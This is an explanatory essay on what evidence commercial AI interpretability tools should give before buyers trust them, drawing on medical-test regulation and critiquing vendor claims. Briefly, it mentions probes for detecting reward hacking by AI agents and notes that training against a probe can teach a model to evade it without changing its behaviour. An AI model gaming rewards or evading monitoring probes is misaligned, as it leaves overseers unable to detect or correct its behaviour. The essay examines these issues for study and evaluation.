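# What evidence a commercial interpretability tool should provide before its claims are trusted

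## What interpretability tools read and what their makers claim

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. An interpretability tool is a product that reads those internal workings and reports what they mean. Companies now sell such tools to businesses, promising to show what a model has learned, why it goes wrong and how to correct it. A reading is a single output of a tool, whether a number, a picture or a page of text.

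A pharmacy chain might use a model to answer medical questions. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen. The model replies that taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding and that she should speak to a pharmacist first. The answer is right, but the pharmacy would still like to know why the model gave it. The model may have combined the two drug names, or it may send everyone who mentions a prescription drug to a pharmacist. In the second case, it will miss risky pairs sold without a prescription, such as ibuprofen and aspirin.

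### Activations

A language model splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack does arithmetic on the lists it receives and passes new lists to the next. The numbers in these intermediate lists are the model's activations. They change with every word the customer types, while the model's weights are set during training and stay the same for every customer. At one layer, the token "ibuprofen" may have several thousand unlabeled activations.

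Many researchers study individual neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a unit in the middle of a layer whose output is a single number. A neuron fires when that number is unusually high or low. The team, at the interpretability company Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If that holds more widely, a small share of the activations accounts for most of a model's prediction on any given question, and a tool has to find those activations and describe them in words.

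### From activations to readings

An **input heatmap** colours each word of the question by how much it influenced the answer. The software can measure this by deleting the word and recording how far the probability of the answer falls, or by computing a gradient, which is the rate at which that probability changes when the numbers representing the word change slightly. On the pharmacy's question, the heatmap would probably highlight both drug names. Because it gives one value per word and none for the pair, it can't show whether the model combines the two drugs or reacts to each name separately.

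A **probe** is a small classifier that learns to detect one property from the activations. The developer collects a few thousand questions, labels each as involving a dangerous combination or not, runs them through the model and stores the activations from one layer. The usual probe then computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers the probe learns from the labelled questions, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The warfarin question might score 0.93. Probes are cheap to run, since the model has to compute the activations anyway. In Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), researchers built probes for reward hacking, which is when an AI agent earns a high score by cheating at its task, and they report detection in real time. A high score shows that the activations carry the information. It doesn't show that the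 model used the information in writing its answer.

Probes also find only what the developer thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, starts with no such list. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recounts the problem that made SAEs popular: single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, most famously one in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network short of neurons folds unrelated concepts together. An SAE is a second network that tries to unfold them. In a common version it turns the activations h into a much longer list of features f, then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from those features, and training minimises

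‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A person or a language model then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it, such as "drug interactions".

The pharmacy sees only the label, which depends on two approximations. The second network rebuilds the activations imperfectly, and the label generalises from a sample of texts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of how labels go wrong. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" on two unrelated questions, one about who wrote a Gospel and one about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper. The neuron's machine-written description doesn't mention the name. It covers the inputs that make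 the neuron fire but not what the neuron adds to the answer. Labels for SAE features usually come from the same kind of procedure and can have the same gap.

Researchers have not settled which unit a tool should read. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, proposes, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image model that persuaded much of the field to accept it, and that researchers can study neurons directly without training a second network. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, the tools in Goodfire's own product include SAEs, which are second networks of this kind.

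A **circuit** is a subset of a model's components and connections that a tool identifies as producing a given behaviour. Finding one requires intervening on the model. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes a Goodfire method that removes candidate components one by one. If removing a component leaves the output unchanged, researchers conclude that it played no part. They can also replace a component's activations with those from another question. For the pharmacy, an engineer might replace the activations for "ibuprofen" with those for "knee bandage", one component at a time, and note where the warning disappears.

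The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a mistake that models made consistently. They said, for example, that someone who has had four drinks should drive home three people who have had eight each. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to one neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough, and turning the neuron up corrected the answer. This is better evidence than a heatmap or a probe score because changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour, though it covers only one neuron and one question. Balsam calls this sort of adjustment "cheating" as a solution but values it as proof of cause.

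The newest kind of reading is a **diagnosis by an AI agent**. The customer types a question, such as why the model misses some dangerous combinations. The agent, a language model that can write and run code, chooses among the methods above, runs the experiments and writes up the results. The pharmacy might receive a page explaining that its model reacts to prescription drug names but ignores which drugs are paired.

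Tigges and colleagues measured how well their agents described single neurons. A second model used each description to guess whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what makes a particular neuron fire. In a harder test, a model simulated the neuron's strong firings token by token from the description alone. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. These scores do not carry over to a diagnosis of why a product fails, which involves many more components than one neuron.

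### Silico and Clarity

Goodfire launched Silico in April 2026. It combines the kind of agent just described with a workspace for training and examining models. According to AI Engineer, Silico's tools include probes, SAEs, causal analysis and data attribution (tracing behaviour back to training examples), and its uses include language models, life sciences, robotics and vision. Verdantix, an analyst firm, says individual researchers download Silico to a Mac and companies can run it on their own infrastructure.

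The Cognitive Revolution reports that enterprise customers pay $1,000 a month per seat, and that research projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can cost seven figures. In the interview, Balsam says that the subscription includes enough credit for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, that customers who use their own computers pay nothing extra for computing, and that Goodfire is "not currently making significant money at this price". The offer may be changing, since the site menu on Goodfire's September article about reward hacking links to Silico and a pricing page, but the menu on the November neuron article by Tigges and colleagues links to neither.

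The Cognitive Revolution names Baseten and Prime Intellect among the users. Baseten is studying how to make a model's working memory more compact, and Prime Intellect is automating the later stages of training. Balsam presents the ability to open the code behind a result and check it as part of the product. Both companies build or run models and have engineers who can do this, but a pharmacy chain may not.

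The agents inside Silico run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Goodfire adds infrastructure for very large models, plus prompts and tools that its researchers wrote by hand. Balsam says users consistently find that Silico has better research taste than other tools, meaning that it chooses better questions and experiments. He hopes to make that difference "more quantitative", so for now the claim is based on user reports.

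Investors have been less cautious. SiliconANGLE reported that Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Later that year, The Information published *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

Guide Labs' platform, Clarity, runs on the company's own model, Steerling-8B, instead of reading a customer's existing model. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B from the start to work through concepts that people can understand. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced the platform on 3 June as an invitation-only research preview. Clarity looks like an ordinary chatbot with an extra panel. The user clicks a chunk of the answer and sees the concepts behind it, along with the passages of training data that most resemble that chunk. A steering button strengthens or suppresses a concept.

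The pharmacy would therefore have to replace its model to get these readings. It should also treat the training-data panel as a list of similar passages. A leaflet on warfarin may closely resemble the answer without being the text the model learned it from. Heatmaps of the prompt were not yet available at launch. Plant and Guo list input attribution among future features, but the home page for Guide Labs' *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems* already advertises knowing "which part of the prompt is responsible for the output". A buyer who needs that feature should ask to see it working.

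### What buyers want to decide

Debugging is the most modest use of these tools. An engineer who follows a wrong diagnosis usually finds out soon, because the repair doesn't work. When a training run collapsed and the model began every answer with the same token, one Silico user rescued the run by editing the model's weights and could see at once that variety had returned.

Changing how a model trains is a bigger commitment. Goodfire says it used interpretability to guide training and cut an LLM's hallucinations, its confident false statements, by 58%, with no loss on standard benchmarks. It also says each intervention cost about a ninetieth as much as having another language model judge the answers. A customer can check the claimed reduction by counting false statements before and after training, whether or not anyone's account of the model's internals is correct.

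Claims that affect the decision to release a model are harder to check. Goodfire promises on its product page that customers can see whether predictions come from "real understanding of biology, reasoning, or the physical world" or from spurious correlations. It also offers to diagnose failures before they occur in production. For a model trained on heart ultrasound video, Goodfire says its analysis revealed which features encoded "real clinical understanding of motion and anatomy". A hospital could easily take that as a reason to use the model on patients.

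Plant and Guo make a stronger claim with less evidence. They asked Steerling to describe a computer scientist, and it described a man. When they suppressed a concept labelled "Person-Role Nouns", it gave a gender-neutral description, and they concluded that one could be "more confident in this chatbot's ability to support the hiring process". They had shown only that the wording of one answer changed. They did not test whether the model would rank a woman's application fairly.

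Some buyers also have to satisfy a regulator or an auditor. Guide Labs describes its systems as "interpretable and auditable", and a company that must explain an automated decision could hand over the list of concepts as its explanation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of the outside assessors. In each of these uses, the buyer needs separate evidence that the reading is accurate, that it tracks the behaviour that matters and that acting on it leads to better decisions.

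### Scoring a reading against the truth

Medicine has standard terms for scoring a test. Suppose the pharmacy gathers 1,000 customer questions, and two experienced pharmacists mark 100 of them as involving a dangerous combination. Their verdict is the reference standard, the best available independent answer to score the probe's readings against. The probe flags 90 of those 100, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 90%. Of the 900 harmless questions, it flags 45 and leaves 855 unflagged, so its specificity, the share of non-cases that it does not flag, is 95%. Both figures are necessary, because a probe that flagged every question would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

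The heatmap, the circuit and the agent's diagnosis are supposed to reveal whether the model relied on the dangerous combination when it answered. The pharmacists can't verify this, although they can settle whether a question involves such a combination. The buyer has no reference standard for checking most claims about why a model did something.

Goodfire's work for Prima Mente, a healthcare company and early customer, shows how this happens even when both sides are careful. Prima Mente uses its model to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA. Goodfire concluded that the model relies mainly on the length of the fragments. According to SiliconANGLE, the scientific literature contained no data on whether length has any diagnostic significance. That made the finding interesting, but it also meant that nobody could check it against published research. Goodfire may well be right,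 but confirming the finding would take new experiments on the model and on patients' blood.

Guide Labs says its team has shown that models trained only for narrow performance produce explanations mostly unrelated to how they decide, and that such explanations "can actively mislead". The company offers this as a reason to buy a model with interpretability built in, but the pharmacy would still have to check that model's explanations. If an agent reported that the pharmacy's model combines the two drug names when it actually reacts to any prescription drug, the report would have the same charts and confident prose as a correct one, and the model's warfarin answer would be right in both cases.

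## How regulators of medical tests separate accuracy from usefulness

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestive system. People with one faulty copy of the CFTR gene are healthy carriers, but a child of two carriers has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. A couple planning a pregnancy can have their blood tested for a fixed set of CFTR mutations. Reviewers judge a test like this on its analytic validity, clinical validity and clinical utility, and it can do well on one and badly on another.

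### One blood test, three kinds of evidence

Analytic validity (device regulators write "analytical") is a test's ability to measure its target accurately and reliably. Palomaki, McClain and Haddow (2005), in *ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests*, reported that laboratories running the cystic fibrosis test gave the right answer on about 98% of samples with a mutation and about 99.7% of samples without one.

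Clinical validity is the ability to detect or predict the disorder, and here the results are much weaker. Even if the laboratory read every sample correctly, the panel would identify 78% of non-Hispanic white carrier couples and only 42% of African American ones, because it leaves out many mutations. *The Evaluation of Genomic Applications in Practice and Prevention (EGAPP™) initiative* (Teutsch, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes a version that covers the 23 most common mutations out of more than 1,000. The test identifies a couple only if both partners' mutations are on the panel. If it covers 88.3% of the mutations in a population, it finds 0.883 × 0.883, or about 78%, of the carrier couples. At 65% coverage, it finds 42%.

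The disease is also rarer among African Americans (1 in 15,100) than among white people (1 in 2,500). Multiplying these rates by four gives the share of couples in which both partners are carriers. Among 100,000 white couples, there would be about 160 carrier couples, and the test would find 125 of them. Among 100,000 African American couples, there would be about 26, and the test would find 11.

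Clinical utility is the balance of benefit and harm when people use the test. Palomaki and colleagues found that both the methods and the data to judge this were lacking. Professional bodies had introduced policies for offering the test in 2001, before the review. Nobody had shown that screening left couples better off, though offering it may still have been reasonable, since some couples want to know their status whatever they then decide.

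The three terms became standard through ACCE, a process for reviewing genetic tests that the Foundation for Blood Research developed with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). ACCE stands for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. According to the CDC's *Introduction to ACCE*, the process builds on a method by Wald and Cuckle and on terms from a US government advisory committee on genetic testing. Reviewers first define the disorder, test and population, then work through 44 questions. Palomaki and colleagues warn that a full review is expensive and that few tests justify one. The US National Academies kept the same three measures in *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017).

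Ideally, one study would compare the health of people who took a test with that of people who didn't. Teutsch and colleagues, who describe the expert panel that adopted much of ACCE's method, write that such direct evidence is rarely available. The panel therefore builds a chain of evidence from separate studies of the test's technical performance, then the link between the gene and the disorder, and finally whether results change treatment and improve health.

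Galleri, a blood test that screens for many cancers at once, has been studied directly in a trial of 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in England (CLP, 2026). Everyone had standard screening, and one group also had Galleri once a year for three rounds. The trial mainly tested whether adding Galleri reduced combined stage III and IV diagnoses of 12 cancers. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports a rate ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14), which means the trial detected no reduction.

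Stage IV diagnoses alone fell by 14%, and by 26% in the third round. The University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers* presents the hopeful interpretation that doctors can try to cure more patients if they catch the disease before stage IV. The result is promising, but the interval for the 14% runs up to 0.998, where 1 would mean no effect, and a count of diagnoses by stage doesn't show whether anyone lived longer. CLP's report opens with the 26%, the most favourable of these figures. Before reading a study's results, a buyer of any test should find out what the study set out to show.

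### What a US laboratory has to prove

In the United States, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the tests that manufacturers sell. A laboratory developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the laboratory must establish six characteristics of such a test, plus any others the test needs, before it reports a patient's result. The table explains the six characteristics for a blood potassium test and gives a rough equivalent of each for the pharmacy's probe for dangerous drug combinations.

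| Characteristic | Blood potassium test | The pharmacy's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results agree with the true concentration | Scores agree with the pharmacists' verdicts |
| Precision | Repeated runs on one sample give nearly the same number | Repeated runs on one question give nearly the same score |
| Analytical sensitivity | The smallest amount the test can detect | The faintest sign of a combination that still raises the score, such as a misspelt brand name |
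| Analytical specificity | Other substances in the sample do not distort the result | Harmless content, such as one prescription drug on its own, does not raise the score |
| Reportable range | The concentrations over which results are reliable | The kinds and lengths of question over which scores are reliable |
| Reference interval | Normal values in healthy people | Normal scores on harmless questions |

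A laboratory that buys an FDA-cleared test and leaves it unmodified has less to check, but it must still show through its own testing that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy, precision and reportable range. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients.

All six characteristics in the table describe the measurement, and a laboratory could establish all of them for a molecule unrelated to any disease. According to an advertiser-funded article for ADLM, a laboratory medicine association, CLIA does not specifically address clinical validation, which the FDA does require of manufacturers. A laboratory may need evidence of clinical utility only when it wants an insurer to pay for the test.

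In *FDA and CMS Statement*, Shuren and Hughes (2024), then the head of the FDA's device centre and the acting chief medical officer of CMS, wrote that CMS "does not have the expertise to assure that tests work". They opposed expanding CLIA to cover this job and wanted the FDA to do it. They said some laboratory developed tests could have led doctors to overtreat or undertreat heart disease, or to misdiagnose Alzheimer's.

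For decades the FDA chose not to enforce its device rules on these tests, because they began as simple products that laboratories made in small numbers for local patients. On 6 May 2024 it tried to change this by adding "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of a diagnostic product. Laboratory industry groups sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA declined to appeal. The agency restored the old wording on 19 September 2025, according to its *Laboratory Developed Tests* page.

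FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimates that dropping the rule saves about $1.4 billion a year but loses about $3.7 billion a year in benefits. The ranges around the two figures overlap, and neither includes any effect on innovation. The American Hospital Association argued that the rule would have pushed small hospital laboratories to stop offering safe and effective tests. Both FDA and the association may be right, because demanding more evidence keeps some bad tests from patients and also some good ones. A company that sets an evidence standard for interpretability tools will face the same trade-off on a smaller scale.

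### Medical software and the European rules

Medical software may output a score that no doctor has ever used, so regulators also want to know whether the score has any connection with disease. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, agreed in June 2017 on three questions for makers of medical software. The FDA adopted the text that December as *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017).

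- Valid clinical association: does evidence link the software's output to the condition it targets?
- Analytical validation: does the software process its input correctly and produce accurate, reliable and precise output?
- Clinical validation: does using that output achieve the intended purpose, in the intended patients, in the course of real care?

Goodfire's finding about DNA fragment length in Prima Mente's Alzheimer's model shows why the association between a measurement and a disease needs its own evidence. A company could build software that measures fragment length perfectly and still have no published data linking it to Alzheimer's. IMDRF calls such an association novel rather than well established. A manufacturer that cannot produce evidence for the association can change the software or narrow its intended use to one that its evidence does support.

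IMDRF's third question separates accuracy from usefulness less clearly than ACCE does. IMDRF defines a clinically meaningful output by its positive impact on health, but its examples of suitable measures include sensitivity and specificity, which describe accuracy. A manufacturer could report only those two figures and claim to have done clinical validation. Under ACCE, a reviewer would count them as clinical validity and leave clinical utility blank.

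IMDRF also scales scrutiny to risk. Its categories run from I, which includes software that informs care for a condition that isn't serious, to IV, which covers software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition. Independent review of the evidence matters more for riskier uses.

The FDA withdrew its version on 7 January 2026. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a wider deregulatory push. A day earlier, the agency had revised its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions, removing a discussion of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Manufacturers lost a shared checklist, but their legal duties did not change because the 2017 document had never been binding. The three questions are still useful to a buyer.

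European regulators drew on the same text. The EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples taken from the body, requires manufacturers to provide evidence of scientific validity, analytical performance and, where applicable, clinical performance. *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), from MDCG, a group of member-state representatives, explains how this works for software. Scientific validity is the EU's name for IMDRF's valid clinical association. Clinical performance, which is close to ACCE's clinical validity, means that results correlate with a particular condition in the people the test is for.

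The EU manufacturer must therefore address a question that CLIA leaves out, but it does not generally have to show that patients live longer or recover sooner. Under the regulation, a diagnostic's benefit is the accurate medical information it provides, because the final outcome depends on what further tests and treatments are available. This is fair to the maker of a good test for an untreatable disease. The supplier of an interpretability tool could similarly argue that its tool only has to find faults, which the customer must then fix. That argument is reasonable for a debugging tool but much weaker for one presented as grounds for deploying a model.

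### Four criteria for AI explanations

CLIA and the diagnostics rules concern tests on patients. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the FDA, proposes four criteria for evaluating the explanations that come with an AI model. It is a research proposal, not agency policy. The researchers wrote it for medical imaging, with doctors as the users, but they intend it to apply to other kinds of explanation.

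- Consistency: similar inputs should get similar explanations. A slight rotation of an X-ray image should not move the highlighted area.
- Plausibility: the explanation should match what a human expert would point to. For pneumonia, a heatmap should highlight the part of the lung where a radiologist sees signs of the disease.
- Fidelity: the explanation should agree with the mechanism that the model really used.
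- Usefulness: the explanation should help the user do the task, which requires it to be both relevant to the task and understandable to someone who is not an AI expert.

Lago and colleagues insist on evaluating explanations in this order. Consistency comes first because an unstable explanation is unreliable whatever else it gets right. Plausibility is next because an explanation that makes no sense to an expert may offer little insight. Fidelity follows because a sensible-looking explanation can still misrepresent the model. Usefulness comes last because it takes more resources to test. Researchers can check the other criteria on data they already have, but testing usefulness requires a study in which medical professionals work with and without the explanation.

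The researchers tried the first three criteria on two methods of drawing heatmaps. Eigen CAM finds the dominant patterns in a model's internal activations and highlights the parts of the image where they occur. Ablation CAM removes parts of the model one at a time and measures how much each contributed to the prediction. The test images were 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a single lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where every lesion was. The model was a lesion detector. In fatty breast tissue, the easiest case, it had perfectly separated images with and without lesions when the lesions had a radius of 7 mm. The researchers used 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes.

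To test consistency, they varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images, then turned each heatmap back and compared it with the original. The detector's accuracy stayed stable but the heatmaps shifted noticeably, so a user would have seen different explanations for equally good predictions. However, some of the changes to the images were large. One example used a 50-degree rotation, far more than a patient's small movement would cause.

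Ablation CAM did significantly better on plausibility, measured by how far the most highlighted area overlapped with the lesion. Eigen CAM picks up broad patterns across the image and can miss a small lesion.

The researchers tested fidelity by altering the model or the image. When they replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, a faithful heatmap should have changed because the model it described no longer existed. They also masked the area that each heatmap highlighted most and ran the detector again. Accuracy fell when they masked Ablation CAM's area but held up when they masked Eigen CAM's, so the detector had not needed the area Eigen CAM highlighted. They concluded that Ablation CAM had the higher fidelity. One of their illustrations is less convincing. They present a heatmap as faithful because it changed a great deal after masking, but the detector's prediction stayed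 the same, so the masked area was not essential to the prediction.

Requiring an explanation to pass a plausibility test after a fidelity test can hide a model's faults from doctors. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted the background would have high fidelity but low plausibility. They say evaluators should score the two independently, but they also want an explanation to pass both tests before any doctor sees it. The heatmap that exposed the flaw would fail the plausibility test, so doctors would never see it. A buyer who wants to find faults should measure plausibility but not reject a tool because its explanations score low on it.

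They did not test usefulness, and the earlier work they cite shows why it needs a test, because whether information helped people depended on how it was presented. In one study, people took 140% longer on average to answer questions when they had a structured diagram of the model's reasoning, while ordinary heatmaps did not change their speed. Adding interactive arrows to the diagram left the information much the same but cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%.

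The framework also has no pass mark. Lago and colleagues say that each application needs its own justified thresholds. A supplier could fill in their proposed reporting card, score poorly on every line and still have followed the framework. The buyer has to decide which scores are good enough, preferably before seeing them.

### How far the analogy with medicine goes

The medical terms apply to interpretability tools with small changes. A tool has analytical validity if its readings are accurate and repeatable. It has predictive validity, the counterpart of clinical validity, if those readings track the behaviour the buyer cares about. It has decision usefulness, the counterpart of clinical utility, if people who use it make better decisions than people who don't. Consistency and fidelity belong to analytical validity. None of the FDA researchers' criteria directly covers predictive validity,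 since an explanation can be faithful on 150 images and reveal little about what the model will do on the next thousand.

Suppose the agent is right that the pharmacy's model ignores which drugs are paired. The pharmacy would still need to know whether the model misses dangerous pairs in customers' questions, and whether the report would help its staff make a better decision about releasing the model. The cystic fibrosis panel missed more than half of African American carrier couples, so it also seems worth checking each group of users separately. A probe built on questions in English, for example, may miss dangerous combinations in Spanish.

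The analogy is weakest on the reference standard. A laboratory can check a cystic fibrosis result by sequencing the gene another way, but buyers have no comparable check for most claims about why a model did something. A patient's CFTR gene also stays the same from year to year, while a supplier can retrain a model overnight, and a probe trained on the old activations may then give meaningless scores. Developers can even train a model to lower a probe's score, which may teach the model to evade the probe without changing the underlying behaviour. Finally, asking one model 142,250 questions gives evidence about only that model, unlike testing 142,250 different people.

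Claims about an AI model's mechanism are far cheaper to test than claims about a patient's body. A medical trial needs thousands of patients partly because nobody can both take a test and not take it. An engineer can copy a model exactly, change one component and put the same question to both copies, as often as the budget allows. Copying the model helps less in testing whether a tool improves decisions, because that depends on the staff who read its report and still requires a study with people.

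## Writing the claim down so that it can be tested

Experiments on a copied model are easy to run, but they reveal little about whether a supplier's claim is true until the supplier has said which result would prove it wrong. On its product page, Goodfire promises to show when predictions come from "real understanding of biology" but names no model, no kind of prediction and no error rate. If a customer found a mistake in Silico's results, Goodfire could reply that its claim didn't cover that model.

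A statement of intended use removes this escape. For an interpretability tool it needs six parts, and for the pharmacy's probe they might be:

1. What the tool reads: a score from 0 to 1 for whether a question involves a dangerous drug combination.
2. Models and versions: the pharmacy's model as it stood on 1 March, and no later version.
3. Inputs: customers' questions in English, up to 200 words long.
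4. User: a pharmacist with no training in machine learning.
5. Decision: whether the pharmacist checks the model's answer before the customer sees it.
6. Cost of each kind of error: a missed combination may put a customer in hospital, while a false alarm takes two minutes of the pharmacist's time.

The costs determine the score at which the pharmacist should step in. If the score is an accurate probability p, a check is worthwhile when

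p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the pharmacist should check every answer that scores above 0.01. A supplier that recommends a cut-off of 0.5 has assumed that the two errors are equally bad.

### The claim about cost

Goodfire claims on its home page to reduce hallucinations by 58%, with "no degradation in standard benchmarks", at about a ninetieth of what a language-model judge would cost per intervention. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment behind these claims. It started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. One probe finds each factual claim in an answer, and another estimates the chance that the claim is false. When that chance reaches 70%, the model has to maintain, retract or correct the claim.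 Two more probes grade the retraction or correction, and training rewards the model for good grades. The probes were trained on labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, produced using web searches.

The cost comparison also uses Gemini as the judge. Training for 300 steps requires grading about 9.8 million retractions and corrections. At $35 per thousand web searches, grading them with Gemini would have cost $344,064. The probes took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs at $2.40 per GPU-hour, which comes to $3,818, or 90 times less.

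Nobody ran the Gemini version, so the comparison covers only the prices of the two kinds of grade. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's grades might have trained the model more efficiently. They also counted only Gemini's search fees, which understates its price.

The larger omission is the cost of building the probes. Gemini first had to check about 5 million factual claims, twice each and in batches of ten, and then grade about 660,000 retractions and corrections. If each request used one search, the search fees would come to roughly $58,000. The saving on a first run would then be five- to sixfold, and it would approach 90-fold only if the customer used the same probes for many runs. Goodfire's web article on the work, *Features as Rewards*, puts the cost of all 360 training steps at about $2,500, which is less than the paper's figure for grading alone over 300 steps.

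The 58% also needs to be stated carefully, because the retrained model on its own makes 10% fewer false statements. To reach 58%, the customer has to keep the probes running while the model writes, generate 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and insert the chosen one into the answer. False statements then fall from about 17.5 to 7.4 per answer, not counting those that the model goes on to correct or retract. Training contributes to this, because the original Gemma achieves a reduction of only about 31% with the probes and inserted corrections.

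The benchmark scores are for the retrained model without the inserted corrections. Nine of the ten scores moved by a point or less, but MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. A customer who had written down "no benchmark falls by more than one point" would count the claim as refuted, while one who had allowed three points would accept it. The score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, is weak evidence either way, because a test that misses most of a model's ability is poor at detecting damage to it. The team measured the original Gemma at 23.3 on MATH, against a published 83.8, and suggest that differences in prompting and scoring may explain the gap.

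The home page omits the errors, which the paper reports in detail. In the full system, the probes miss 44% of false statements. About 15% of their flags fall on true statements, or nearly one per answer. The retrained model almost never maintains a true statement after a flag, whereas the original Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of them. In about 3% of answers, a wrong correction spoils everything that follows. When the team asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model said it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said, which a law firm might consider worse than a few wrong dates.

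A testable version of the claim would address a team that trains models and is deciding whether to replace its judge with probes. It would cover long factual answers from one version of Gemma, and it would count as errors both the false statements the system missed and the true ones it retracted. The claim would be true if and only if the full system at least halved false statements, kept the total cost, including labels, below a stated sum, and lowered no benchmark by more than a stated margin.

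Goodfire's strongest published evidence is for the drop in false statements, which held across three training runs on 999 questions kept out of training. But Gemini did both the labelling and the counting, so any systematic error it makes would affect both. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, and Goodfire has posted answers from before and after training online for selected questions. An independent count by human fact-checkers would be better evidence.

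### The causal ladder

It hardly matters to the cost claim whether the probes describe how Gemma works, since they only have to grade well. A claim that predictions rest on real biology is a claim about causes, and it needs a different kind of evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the pharmacy, its three rungs are:

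- Association: do certain activations tend to occur when the model gives a warning? A probe can answer this.
- Intervention: if an engineer changes those activations, does the model warn customers more or less often? Answering this requires experiments on the model.
- Counterfactual: would the model have left out the warning to the woman who asked about warfarin and ibuprofen if its activations had been different on that occasion?

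Evidence from one rung can't support a claim on a higher one because it fits too many explanations. Suppose two models give identical warnings on the pharmacy's test questions. In model A, a feature for the dangerous drug pair triggers the warning. In model B, any prescription drug triggers it, and the feature for the pair is present but doesn't affect the answer. A probe for the pair would do equally well on both models, however many questions the developer added. Switching the feature off would distinguish them, because model A would stop warning customers and model B would keep warning them.

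Interventions can mislead too. If changing one group of components removes the warning, the engineer has found a way to control the warning on the questions tested. Changing other groups may work just as well, so the result doesn't show that this group is "the mechanism". It is also a mistake to assume that a component plays no part because removing it changes nothing. In a redundant model, other components may compensate for the missing one. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied one such model, Geneformer, which was trained on data from single cells.

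Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without stronger assumptions about the model. That seems too strict for the simplest cases. An engineer who fixes the model's random choices can rerun the woman's question with one activation changed and see whether the warning disappears. Claims about concepts are harder to test. To find out whether the model would have warned her if it hadn't recognised the pair, the engineer has to know which activations represent the pair and what to hold fixed while changing them.

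### From "active when" to "makes"

Small changes of wording often make a report's claims stronger without any new evidence. A tool finds a feature that is active on questions that lead to a warning, and a language model labels it "drug interactions". The supplier's report says that the pharmacy's model "represents" drug interactions with this feature. A summary for managers then says that the feature makes the model warn customers. Nobody has run another experiment, so the evidence still shows only an association between the feature and the warnings.

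Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire rightly require evidence that interventions systematically change a model's behaviour before claiming that the model uses what a probe detects.

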